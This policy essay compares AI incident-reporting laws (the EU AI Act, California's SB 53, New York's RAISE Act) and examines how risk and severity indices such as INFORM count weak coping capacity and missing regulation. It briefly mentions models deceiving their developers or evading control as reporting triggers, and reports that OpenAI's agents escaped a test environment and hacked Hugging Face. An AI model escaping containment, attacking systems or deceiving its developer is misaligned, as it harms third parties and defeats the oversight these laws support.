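Three laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act calls them "serious incidents". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, uses "critical safety incident", a term New York's RAISE Act has also adopted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws. The text of California's law is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York's definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and the state's deadlines are in the Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

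| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California |
| Triggers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control of a model; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | As in California |
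| Usual deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Urgent cases | No separate deadline beyond those above | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | As in California |
| When it applies | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force | From 1 January 2027 |

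A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who steals them can run the model. The two American laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

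These triggers are a poor guide to severity. The voice-cloning frauds in Country B cost 1,000 families $10,000 each, or $10 million a year. No report would be due, because that total is 1% of the California threshold even if all the frauds could be counted as a single incident, and because human fraudsters direct them. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activities of the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. Victims would be no less injured in those cases, so the exclusions make sense only as limits on what a developer must answer for.

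The EU's reporting deadlines don't follow severity either. A provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure but 10 days to report a death. These deadlines would be hard to defend as a ranking of harms, but they may be reasonable as a schedule for action, since the authorities might have to find emergency power for a hospital long before anyone has worked out why the grid failed.

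Under one of the EU triggers, an infringement of duties under EU law to protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. Without such a duty this trigger cannot apply, so a regulatory gap makes the label less likely, whereas it would raise a score that adds points for missing regulation. The FDA's recall classes similarly apply only to products that violate the law.

California's law defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the section on reporting, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the section on whistleblowers, where the term helps determine which employees get protection, damage to property is enough. This may be a drafting accident, but it would also be reasonable to protect employees who work on a broader range of problems than the state wants companies to report.

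### Testing the triggers against their purpose

On this view, one can criticise a label by asking whether its criteria fit the purpose of the duty it triggers. The European Commission says the EU's reporting duty is meant to detect risks early and enable quick action, among other aims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later. Both purposes seem to call for reports about near misses as well as about people who have already been hurt.

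Most of the triggers require actual harm. Lawmakers narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer. The European rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk are broader in this respect. Developers have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

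In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

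The hack might deserve a fairly low score on a scale that measured only harm to victims, since nobody died, but a government could still learn from it. Drug safety handles this better, because E2A gives weight to whether an event is new. A reporting law for AI could do the same by covering any unexpected behaviour that would change a reasonable regulator's view of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The difficulty would be writing the law precisely enough for a company to know when it had broken it.

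*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) makes a more specific proposal. It calls for a report before any harm has occurred if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. Suppose a developer notices that its model has given a user detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer cannot see what the user does next, and by the time anyone falls ill it may be too late to intervene. Only the second condition describes how bad the harm would be. The other two concern the ability to respond, and are included because they explain why the developer should report immediately.

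Wider triggers also have drawbacks, because companies would send more reports and officials could overlook an important one among hundreds of minor ones. Public databases can be more inclusive because nobody faces a penalty for leaving something out. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while regulators have tended to choose narrower definitions. A supporter of this view would accept that difference, since a database for researchers and a legal duty to report have different purposes.

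### Readers who take the label for severity

Critics can reply that none of this matters if readers treat "serious" and "high-risk" as measures of severity anyway. In ordinary English, a serious injury is a bad one. The ICH evidently expected the confusion, because E2A includes a note explaining that "serious" and "severe" are not synonyms. The AI Act adds to the confusion because its definition of a "serious incident" includes "serious harm" to health or property. "Serious" is therefore both the label and a degree of harm within its definition, so a reader who thinks the label indicates severity is partly right.

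The confusion could easily mislead people about how much harm there is. California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. If the report lists very few, a newspaper might conclude that AI did very little damage in the state, even though the report would probably leave out the Hugging Face hack and most frauds.

Comparisons between countries would be even less reliable, because a country without a reporting duty may have no officially reported incidents even if AI has harmed many people there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found that rules were missing more often for incident reporting than for any of the other three areas it examined. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 27 were provisions that required or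 recommended some form of reporting, and 78 confirmed that no such provision existed.

The best reply is to change the names and publish more than one measure. A regulator could call a case a "15-day report" instead of a "serious incident", which would describe what the company must do without suggesting a comparison with a broken leg, and record the severity separately. Drug safety rules already allow a company to describe a reaction as mild in intensity and serious for reporting purposes. Similarly, New York's law uses "critical safety incident" to determine whether the developer must report, and severity is one of several factors the state office may consider when deciding whether to pass the report on to other authorities.

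Legislators may dislike such dull names, since "high-risk" sounds more urgent than "Annex III" and helps explain to voters why a law is needed. Existing names are also hard to change once companies and courts are used to them. But where a label has to stay, a separate severity rating next to it would at least let readers see how severe the harm is.

A separate rating would also make up for the main weakness of a yes-or-no label, its inability to rank cases that get the same answer. Under E2A, a death and an overnight hospital stay for a mild rash are both serious. An agency with ten reportable harms and staff to investigate only two needs to know which are worst, and it still has to decide whether a country's inability to cope with a harm should affect that ranking.

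## The view that weak capacity to respond is a separate part of risk

Disaster researchers hold that a country's ability to cope belongs in a ranking of risks, with a score separate from those for the hazard and the people it threatens. A broken leg is equally severe whether a country has many ambulances or few, but an earthquake that breaks 10,000 legs is a greater risk in a country with few, because more of the injured will die or end up disabled. On this view, a missing law can raise the risk score without changing the severity of each injury.

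Supporters of this view start from death tolls. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed well over 100,000 people by most estimates. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, releasing about 500 times as much energy but killing roughly 500 people. Chile had enforced a strict building code for decades, while Haiti had no effective code. Institutions don't explain the whole difference, since the Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to the capital, the Chilean one began offshore, and Haiti was far poorer. Still, building inspectors and working hospitals save lives, and both depend on a functioning state.

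A score that ignores institutions can therefore lead an agency to send aid to the wrong place. Two countries, C and D, might have the same earthquake hazard and equally poor populations. C has a trained rescue service, a building code that inspectors enforce and hospitals with spare beds, while D has very little of any of these. An aid agency can afford to fill one warehouse with tents and medical kits. If it ranks countries by hazard and poverty alone, C and D tie, and it has no basis for choosing between them. If it also counts capacity, it will choose D, where the government is less likely to manage alone.

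Aid agencies use the INFORM Risk Index for such decisions. INFORM is a partnership of UN agencies, donors and technical organisations. According to INFORM, the UN Development Programme has coordinated it since January 2026, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the science. The index identifies countries at risk of emergencies that could overwhelm their own capacity and create a need for international help, according to *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report* (Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek, 2017). The same report says that the World Food Programme uses the index to decide where to prepare for emergencies, and that UNICEF uses an adapted version to set lighter preparedness standards for low-risk countries.

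Capacity is therefore part of what the index is meant to measure. An earthquake that C can handle alone does not create a need for international help, even if many buildings collapse. Measuring how badly a disaster has hurt people would require a different measure, and INFORM publishes a separate Severity Index for crises already under way.

### How INFORM builds the score

The index gives each of 191 countries a score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The 2024 edition had 74 indicators (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*). INFORM sorts the indicators into three dimensions with two categories each. The table shows the main contents of the 2017 edition, which had 54 indicators.

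| Dimension | Category | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and exposure | Natural | People exposed to earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, tropical cyclones and drought |
| Hazard and exposure | Human | Current conflict and the projected risk of conflict |
| Vulnerability | Socio-economic | Poverty and development, inequality, dependence on aid |
| Vulnerability | Vulnerable groups | Refugees and displaced people, disease, child health, recent disasters, food insecurity |
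| Lack of coping capacity | Institutional | Programmes to reduce disaster risk, quality of governance |
| Lack of coping capacity | Infrastructure | Communications, roads, water and sanitation, access to health care |

The vulnerability dimension describes individuals and households, and lack of coping capacity describes institutions and infrastructure. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. Japan has strong institutions, but the Kobe earthquake of 1995 hit an area with 130,000 foreign and migrant workers. Most of them earned low wages in small businesses that the earthquake damaged or destroyed, and government reports on the disaster failed to mention them, according to Marin-Ferrer and colleagues.

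The index accounts for law mainly through its institutional category, and only indirectly. Half of that category comes from countries' own reports on their progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN plan for reducing disaster losses. The other half measures governance with two indicators. The World Bank's government effectiveness measure records perceptions of public services, the civil service and its independence from political pressure, the quality of policy, and the government's commitment to that policy. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index covers the misuse of public power for private gain.

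The calculation for Country D's lack of coping capacity has three steps:

1. **Put every indicator on the same scale.** INFORM subtracts the lowest value on the indicator's scale from the country's value, divides by the width of the scale and multiplies by 10. Government effectiveness runs from −2.5 to 2.5, so D's value of −1.5 becomes 2.0. Because higher must mean worse, INFORM subtracts this from 10, which gives 8.0. D's corruption score of 20 out of 100 also becomes 8.0. D rates its own disaster programmes at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which becomes 5.0.
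2. **Average the indicators within each category.** D's governance score is 8.0. The average of that and the 5.0 for disaster programmes is 6.5, D's institutional score. Its roads, hospitals and telephone networks are worse, with an infrastructure score of 9.0.
3. **Combine the two categories.** INFORM uses a geometric mean here, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, but it reverses the scores first. The result for D is 8.0.

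INFORM reverses the scores because a geometric mean leans towards the lowest number. On a scale where low is good, a country with one excellent score and one terrible score would look better than it should. *Index for Risk Management* (De Groeve, Poljansek and Vernaccini, 2014) sets out the procedure. INFORM subtracts D's scores of 6.5 and 9.0 from 10, which leaves 3.5 and 1.0. It rescales these to a range from 1 to 10 to avoid zeros, which gives 4.15 and 1.9, and takes their geometric mean, about 2.8. It then converts that back to the original range, which gives 2.0, and subtracts it from 10 to get 8.0.

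### Multiplying the three dimensions

The last step combines the three dimensions with equal weights:

risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

The formula in INFORM's *Methodology* applies directly to the three dimension scores, without reversing them at this stage, and published results agree with it. In 2014, the Marshall Islands scored 1.1 for hazard and exposure, 6.8 for vulnerability and 6.9 for lack of coping capacity. The formula gives 3.7, the score De Groeve and colleagues report. With a reversal, the result would have been 5.4.

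Countries C and D both score 4 for hazard and 4 for vulnerability, but C scores 2 for lack of coping capacity and D scores 8. The table shows their results and three cases in which the hazard is close to zero or absent.

| Case | Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Country D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |
| C with almost no hazard | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
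| D with almost no hazard | 0.1 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Poor, badly governed country with no hazard | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

D's lack of capacity is four times C's, and its risk is about 59% higher. Under INFORM's 2017 classes, C would be a low-risk country and D a high-risk one. The boundaries seem to have moved since then. The Philippines scored 5.3 in the 2026 edition, which would have been high in 2017, but BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) lists it as medium.

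An agency cannot tell from the final score what is wrong. A country with a hazard score of 8, a vulnerability score of 4, and institutions good enough to score 4 for lack of capacity would also get 5.0. It might need flood defences, whereas D needs a rescue service. INFORM also publishes the dimension scores, so an agency can check which problem a country has.

The separate scores also help track changes over time. According to INFORM's *Results and data*, coping capacity improved worldwide between the 2016 and 2025 editions, but overall risk rose because more people were exposed to hazards and vulnerability increased. Someone who saw only the total score might conclude that a decade of work on institutions had achieved nothing. In Asia, however, better infrastructure and lower poverty outweighed an increase in hazards.

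Multiplying the dimensions makes capacity matter less where the hazard is low. The gap between C and D is almost two points when the hazard is 4, but about half a point when it is 0.1. With no hazard, the risk is zero however badly the country is governed. That seems right, since a country with no earthquakes doesn't need an earthquake rescue service. An ordinary average would instead give the last country in the table a score of 5.3. The UN's Global Focus Model, one of INFORM's predecessors, added its three dimensions together.

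The drawback is that errors in a very low hazard score have large effects. Raising the hazard from 0.1 to 0.8 doubles the risk score. A low score may also mean that nobody has collected the data. The 2017 edition left out volcanoes, epidemics and industrial accidents, so a country whose main danger was an old chemical plant could have looked safe. A similar score for AI would have the same weakness. If raters gave a new system a hazard score near zero because no one had reported any incidents, the lack of a law governing it would barely raise its risk score, although nobody would yet know whether the system was safe.

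### Capacity in other risk models

The WorldRiskIndex, which the German aid alliance Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft publishes with Ruhr University Bochum, also multiplies its parts but gives coping capacity a smaller role. Since 2022, its score has been the square root of the product of exposure and vulnerability. Vulnerability is the cube root of the product of susceptibility to harm, lack of coping capacity and lack of adaptive capacity. Coping means dealing with a disaster when it happens, and adaptation means making longer-term changes.

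Both indices give equal weight to the parts at each level, but they divide risk into different parts. A fourfold rise in lack of coping capacity, with everything else constant, multiplies the INFORM score by about 1.59 and the WorldRiskIndex score by about 1.26. Making capacity a main dimension of risk rather than a subdivision of vulnerability therefore gives it more influence on the score, even without an explicit decision about its weight.

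Climate scientists have also changed how they relate capacity to risk. Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025) compare two frameworks from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The older one centred on vulnerability, which consisted of exposure, sensitivity and the capacity to adapt. In the newer one, risk results from hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and capacity is part of vulnerability. Bekaert and colleagues point out that such definitions shape what people measure, compare and prioritise.

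In more recent climate research, response is a fourth part of risk, and it can create risk as well as reduce it. A sea wall keeps out ordinary floods, but people may then build houses behind it, and a storm that overtops the wall will destroy more homes than it would have before. Legal responses can have similar effects. If people in Country A know that their bank will refund them, some may take less care over a call from a supposed relative. If the takedown rule makes the voice-cloning service close accounts too quickly, people who have lost the ability to speak could lose access to a copy of their own voice.

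INFORM's formula cannot account for harm caused by a response, because greater capacity always lowers the score. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that the index also cannot represent interactions between its dimensions, such as the possibility that measures to improve coping capacity might also reduce the number of people exposed to a hazard. On the climate account, a rater who counts missing regulation also has to consider any new harm the regulation might cause if enacted.

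### Applying the four-part model to the AI Act

Novelli and colleagues, who put weak oversight under vulnerability and existing legal protection under response, use the climate model to assess AI systems under the EU's AI Act. They object that the Act fixes risk categories largely by broad area of use, so that two systems in the same area can face the same duties even if one is much more dangerous. They trace the Act to a traditional idea of risk, which Novelli and colleagues write as a fraction:

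risk = hazard / safeguards

Under this formula, halving the safeguards doubles the risk, and a hazard with no safeguards has no finite score. De Groeve and colleagues started from a similar formula for disasters, which divides by coping capacity. They then replaced capacity with lack of capacity and multiplied by that instead, which keeps the score between 0 and 10.

The method that Novelli and colleagues propose can be followed for software that screens people who want to rent a flat:

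1. **Describe a real scenario.** "AI in housing" is too broad. A usable scenario would be a letting agency in one city that rejects low-scoring applicants automatically.
2. **Identify the four determinants.** The hazard is that the software wrongly marks people as unreliable. Everyone who applies through the agency is exposed. Applicants who must move within a week are especially vulnerable, and the response includes any right to have a person check the decision.
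3. **Find what drives each determinant, and how the drivers interact.** The errors may come from training data with few recent immigrants in it. If recent immigrants are also the people who can least afford to wait, the two problems make each other worse.
4. **Consider risks from outside the system.** A housing shortage has nothing to do with AI, but it makes a wrongful rejection harder to recover from.
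5. **Test whether the legal burden is proportionate.** The assessor compares the values that the software affects with the effect of the Act's safeguards on those and competing values.

For the last step, Novelli and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who developed a formula for weighing one principle against another. In its usual form, it is:

relative weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

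*I* is how seriously a decision interferes with a principle, *W* is the principle's general importance, and *R* is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores interference as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Without a human check, the software might interfere seriously with applicants' right to equal treatment, which scores 4. Requiring the check might interfere only lightly with the agency's freedom to run its business, which scores 1. If the two principles are equally important and the evidence is equally good, the relative weight is 4. The principles balance at 1, so the requirement is justified. If the evidence of discrimination were half as reliable, the weight would fall to 2.

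This last step makes the method quite different from INFORM. A legal gap can raise the risk in the second step, but it does not settle what the law should require, because the assessor must still weigh the burdens of a new duty. Novelli and colleagues suggest using the method to help the authorities implement the Act, let companies dispute a high-risk label, and guide companies' internal risk management. But the numbers in Alexy's formula are still judgements. A letting agency and a tenants' union could easily disagree about whether an interference was light or serious, and that choice alone can change the result by a factor of four.

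### Governance overlays in CORTEX

CORTEX, a scoring system for AI failures, keeps governance apart from the basic rating of a failure. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, drew on more than 1,200 incidents, including records from the AI Incident Database, and sorted the failures into 29 groups of "vulnerabilities". They use that word as software engineers do, for a weakness in the system, and not for the weakness of the people it might harm. Their score has five layers:

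1. The assessor rates the failure's likelihood and impact, multiplies them, and puts the result through an exponential function that represents aversion to risk.
2. The assessor adjusts for context and governance, with reference to frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the OECD's principles on AI.
3. Technical exposure comes next. It covers problems such as drift, in which a system's behaviour changes over time, poor traceability, and deliberate attacks.
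4. Further adjustments reflect where the organisation uses the system and what risk remains after its safeguards.
5. A simulation repeats the calculation with varied inputs to estimate how unstable the score is and how bad an unlikely outcome could be.

If a chatbot invents drug doses, its likelihood and impact ratings describe the error and what it could do to a patient. An assessor can consider whether a hospital or a games company uses the chatbot, and which rules apply, without changing those two ratings. Muhammad and colleagues intend the score for audits and company risk registers, where a manager may want to know which adjustment produced a high number, and a single total would not show this.

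But stricter governance could either raise or lower a risk score. CORTEX calls its governance factor a tier. If an assessor based the tier on the AI Act's categories, a strictly regulated system would score higher than an unregulated one, because the Act applies its strictest rules to the uses it classifies as most dangerous. In INFORM, by contrast, weaker governance raises a country's score. Both approaches could be sensible, since strict regulation can be a sign that lawmakers saw a serious danger, and missing regulation can mean that nobody will deal with one. If an assessor combined the two in one factor without saying so, readers couldn't interpret the score.

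### General government quality and one specific rule

The obvious objection to using INFORM's approach outside disasters is that the overall quality of a government is a poor guide to whether the country has a particular rule. The United States and Britain both do fairly well on government effectiveness, but only Britain has a refund rule for customers who are tricked into sending money. Even a country with a weak government may have one capable agency, such as a central bank that makes banks pay refunds.

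The indicator's small weight is also a problem. Government effectiveness is half of governance, which is half of the institutional category, which is half of lack of coping capacity, which is a third of the index, so its nominal weight is about 1 in 24, or 4%. If Country B introduced a refund rule for voice-cloning victims, perceptions of its whole civil service would hardly change, and the even smaller change in its INFORM score would be lost in rounding.

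For earthquakes, the general measure is easier to defend. A large earthquake strains hospitals, roads, police, telephone networks and the civil service at the same time, so it makes sense to measure the whole state. Some evidence also supports using stand-ins such as maternal mortality. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues added it to the index partly because earlier research had found that it correlates with deaths in disasters, presumably since both depend on working clinics and passable roads. Victims of voice-cloning fraud, however, need only somebody to close the fraudsters' accounts and somebody to return the money.

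The index's results cannot show that the stand-ins work, because INFORM uses conflict, poverty and weak governance to calculate the score. Countries with these problems would rank near the top even if governance made no difference to how many people died. DKKV, a German association for disaster reduction, nonetheless writes that the results show crises hitting countries with conflict, poverty and weak state structures particularly hard. A fair test would compare countries that suffered similar earthquakes and check whether those with worse governance scores beforehand had more deaths.

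INFORM's institutional category suggests a way to answer the objection, because it combines a specific measure with a general one. The specific measure comes from countries' reports on their own disaster programmes, in which governments may rate themselves too favourably. Governance indicators from outside sources serve as the general measure and as a check on those reports. In the 2017 edition, however, 40 of the 191 countries had no such report. INFORM leaves missing values out of its averages, as Lagüera González and Smallenbroek note, so the category for those countries consisted entirely of the general measure.

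A score for voice-cloning fraud could use the same combination with better specific measures. INFORM already allows this kind of change in its regional versions. The East African one, for instance, adds the financial and economic system to coping capacity. For Country B, a rater could record the share of reported accounts that the service closes within a day and the share of losses that victims recover. If B passed a takedown rule and nobody enforced it, a measure of the written law would drop from 10, the worst score, to 0. Averaging that with a government effectiveness score of 8 would give 4, which is more realistic but still too generous, because the share of accounts closed would not have improved. A general measure of government is therefore most useful when nobody has counted what happens to the victims, and a rater who has those figures should use them instead.

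## The view that a harm is more severe where it cannot be contained or repaired

The fourth view is that missing regulation can make a harm more severe. Its supporters argue that a victim experiences a harm from the first injury until somebody repairs it. If nobody can stop or repair the harm, the victim suffers more, and supporters think a severity rating should reflect that.

Suppose one person in Country A and one in Country B each lose $10,000 to a cloned-voice scam on the same day. The victim's bank in A returns $9,000 after five days, and the victim's bank in B returns nothing. Over the following year, the victim in A is short $10,000 for 5 days and $1,000 for 360 days, while the victim in B is short $10,000 for all 365. Multiplying the money by the time gives 410,000 dollar-days in A and 3.65 million in B, almost nine times as much. A rater who records "$10,000" for both describes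 the initial loss accurately but leaves out this difference.

Health statisticians measure illness in a similar way, multiplying a weight for how bad a condition is by how long it lasts. If the weight is 0.2, a patient who recovers in six months loses a tenth of a year of healthy life. A patient who can't get treatment and stays ill for five years loses a whole year, ten times as much.

However, this calculation gives the same result whether the illness lasted because the patient had no clinic or because the patient refused to go to one. So the argument supports counting the effects of a missing remedy, and people who think severity describes the harm alone can accept that too. Supporters of the fourth view need a further reason to count the missing remedy itself.

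One possible reason is that being left without a remedy is bad in its own right. Human rights lawyers hold that victims are entitled to an effective remedy, and a United Nations working group argued in 2017 that victims should be able to claim a "bouquet of remedies". On this view, the victim in B has suffered two wrongs, a theft and a denial of redress. But the fraudster is responsible for the theft and the state for the lack of redress, so it would be clearer to record two harms than to rate the theft as more severe.

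Another reason is that raters often can't wait to see how long a harm lasts. A week after the fraud, nobody knows how long the victim will be out of pocket, but the lack of a refund rule is good evidence that it will be a long time. That justifies a higher provisional rating, which the rater should lower if the bank then pays voluntarily.

### Corruption and the rule of law inside a severity score

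The *INFORM Severity Index* (Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to humanitarian crises. It defines a crisis's severity by its impact and the conditions people face, and treats the complexity of delivering aid as an aggravating factor. The index therefore counts the difficulty of responding as part of severity. It scores each of three dimensions from 0 to 10.

| Dimension | Main contents | Weight |
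|---|---|---|
| Impact of the crisis | Area and people affected, people displaced, deaths | 33% of the core score |
| Conditions of people affected | How many people need help, and how bad conditions are for the worst off | 66% of the core score |
| Complexity of the crisis | Rule of law, conflict, social divisions, variety of groups affected, obstacles to aid | 30% of the final score |

"Core score" here means the weighted geometric mean of impact and conditions, which supplies the other 70% of the final score. ACAPS's *INFORM Severity Index*, a web page by the organisation that collects the data, lists the weights as 66% for conditions, 33% for impact and 30% for complexity, but the first two are shares of the 70%. As shares of the whole index, conditions have a nominal weight of about 47%, complexity 30% and impact 23%. The difficulty of delivering aid therefore has more weight than the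 number of people killed, displaced or otherwise affected.

The last step of the calculation is an ordinary weighted average:

severity = 0.7 × core score + 0.3 × complexity

If impact and conditions are both 4, the core score is 4. The table shows how complexity changes the result. It also includes a crisis in which people are worse off but aid is easy to deliver.

| Core score | Complexity | Severity | Category |
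|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.4 | Low |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | Low |
| 4 | 8 | 5.2 | Medium |
| 6 | 2 | 4.8 | Medium |

The crises that score 3.4 and 5.2 could have the same number of deaths and hungry people. Poljanšek and colleagues write that a low or medium rating simply means "there are fewer people requiring aid" than in crises with higher ratings, which is wrong in this case. The crisis with a core score of 6 has worse-off victims than the one that scores 5.2, yet it also ranks below it. With complexity at 2, a crisis would need a core score of almost 6.6 to reach 5.2.

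Complexity pulls the average down when it is lower than the core score, so the first crisis in the table falls from 4 to 3.4. Poljanšek and colleagues describe complexity as a magnifier that always increases the final score, but that is true only in comparison with a complexity score of zero. A real magnifier would multiply the core score. If each point of complexity added 5%, a core score of 4 would become 4.4 with complexity at 2 and 5.6 with complexity at 8. Good access for aid workers would then never make a crisis look milder than the victims' own condition suggests.

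Law enters the index mainly through a rule-of-law component with four indicators: Transparency International's corruption index, two expert measures of the rule of law, and Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. The component nominally makes up a sixth of the complexity score and 5% of the final score. If a country's rule-of-law score worsened from 2 to 8, the severity of a crisis there would rise by roughly 0.3 points. None of the indicators directly measures whether a particular rule exists, such as a building code that would have prevented a school from collapsing.

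The index's measure of humanitarian access is closer to what happens in a given crisis. Its nine indicators include violence against aid workers, landmines, bad roads, and officials who deny that anyone needs help. Several of the obstacles are regulations, such as visa requirements for foreign staff, taxes on relief goods and travel permits, so a new regulation can make a crisis more severe in this index. Anyone who wants "unregulated" to raise a severity score has to specify which rule is missing, because more people can die in an earthquake if there is no building code, but fewer can die afterward if foreign surgeons don't need visas.

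Poljanšek and colleagues justify the complexity dimension partly by arguing that a modest shock can leave people in extreme conditions if aid is hard to deliver. But once that has happened, the conditions dimension already reflects it, because it sorts people into five levels, from few or no unmet needs to starvation and death. Adding complexity may then count the same failure twice. The complexity dimension is more useful in the first weeks of a crisis, before anyone has been able to reach the camps and find out who is hungry.

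Capacity also affects which crises get a score at all. ACAPS considers whether a country can manage by itself before adding a crisis to the index. If a flood leaves 50,000 people in need and their government quickly helps all of them, the flood may never appear in the index. That is reasonable for an index that helps donors decide where to send money, but researchers can't use it to count how many people floods have hurt.

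### Irremediability in the UN Guiding Principles

Companies face a similar choice when they decide which of their effects on people to deal with first. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), they judge the severity of an effect on human rights by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its irremediable character. The third criterion makes severity depend partly on whether the effect can be repaired. OpenAI also uses the word "irremediable" in its criteria for the dangers it tracks.

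Suppose a company that makes stone worktops has harmed workers at two factories. At one, 200 workers have silicosis, an incurable lung disease caused by stone dust. At the other, the company has underpaid 200 workers by $2,000 each. The two harms have the same scope, but the silicosis is graver, and no payment can restore the workers' lungs. The company could repair the underpayment this week by transferring $400,000, plus some interest for the delay.

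The meaning of "irremediable" is less clear if the company refuses to pay and the workers have no court to go to. The United Nations' 2012 interpretive guide to the principles that apply to companies defines irremediability as any limits on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Financial compensation is relevant only as far as it can achieve that.

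"Any limits" is broader than physical impossibility, so it could cover a lack of courts, but the definition does not mention courts, law or access to a remedy. The principles deal with access to remedy separately, as the last part of the "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework. Under the official wording, a rater may therefore count a legal gap as irremediability but is not clearly required to.

Whether weak courts make a harm more severe depends partly on who is rating it. The principles on severity are addressed to companies, and the worktop company cannot reasonably call the underpayment irremediable just because no court will force it to pay, since it has the money and knows whom it underpaid. Counting weak courts would also give the company an odd reason to treat the same underpayment as less urgent in a country with good ones. For an outside investor who expects the company to refuse,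 however, the state of the courts is a good guide to whether the workers will ever be paid.

The problem is common. A 2016 report to the UN Human Rights Council repeated an earlier description of national legal remedies for corporate abuses as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile". It added that the difficulties are worse in cross-border cases, because many legal systems focus on what businesses do at home. If the worktop factory belonged to a foreign parent company, the underpaid workers might have no court in which to bring a good claim.

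Under the principles, companies that can't deal with everything at once should also start with the most severe effects and with those that a delay would make irremediable. Early treatment may save a worker's infected hand, for instance, but a month later the surgeon may have to amputate it. The infection deserves attention today even if somebody else's injury is currently worse. This is a good reason to consider whether a harm can be repaired when setting priorities, and it requires no claim about whether the law is adequate.

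### When a health emergency needs outside help

Health officials have used the need for outside help to judge seriousness for about two decades. The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations* (2005) contain a decision instrument, a flowchart that officials use to decide whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event such as an outbreak. They have to notify it if the event meets at least two of four criteria:

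- The public health impact is serious.
- The event is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk of international spread.
- There is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade.

These questions do not apply to a few diseases, including smallpox and polio caused by wild virus. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, for example, provides for notification within 24 hours of a confirmed case of a disease on that list, and for an assessment with the instrument in other cases.

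The regulations come with non-binding guidance on how to apply each criterion. The 2008 printing, *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*, has three questions about seriousness, and a yes to any of them is enough. Two concern the number of cases or deaths and the potential for a high impact. The third is whether "external assistance" is needed to "detect, investigate, respond and control the current event" or to prevent new cases. A country may need help, for example, if it has too few laboratory staff, too little vaccine or protective equipment, or a surveillance system that can't find new cases in time.

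Suppose 40 people in a border town fall ill with a familiar infection. The number is normal for the season and few patients are in danger, but some have recently crossed the border, so there is a significant risk of international spread. No travel or trade restrictions are likely. In Country E, a local laboratory identifies the infection and the health service has enough medicine. Country F has an identical outbreak but no working laboratory, and must ask a neighbouring country to test the samples. E's outbreak meets one criterion for notification and F's meets two, so only F has to notify WHO, although its patients are no sicker.

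The instrument is better evidence that weak capacity should trigger a report than that it makes patients' illness worse. The word "serious" depends directly on the capacity to respond, which appears to support the fourth view strongly, but the word is used here as it is in drug safety, to determine who must send a report. WHO has an obvious reason to hear from a country that can't investigate an outbreak by itself, and that reason would remain if the form's heading were "notify WHO if you need help".

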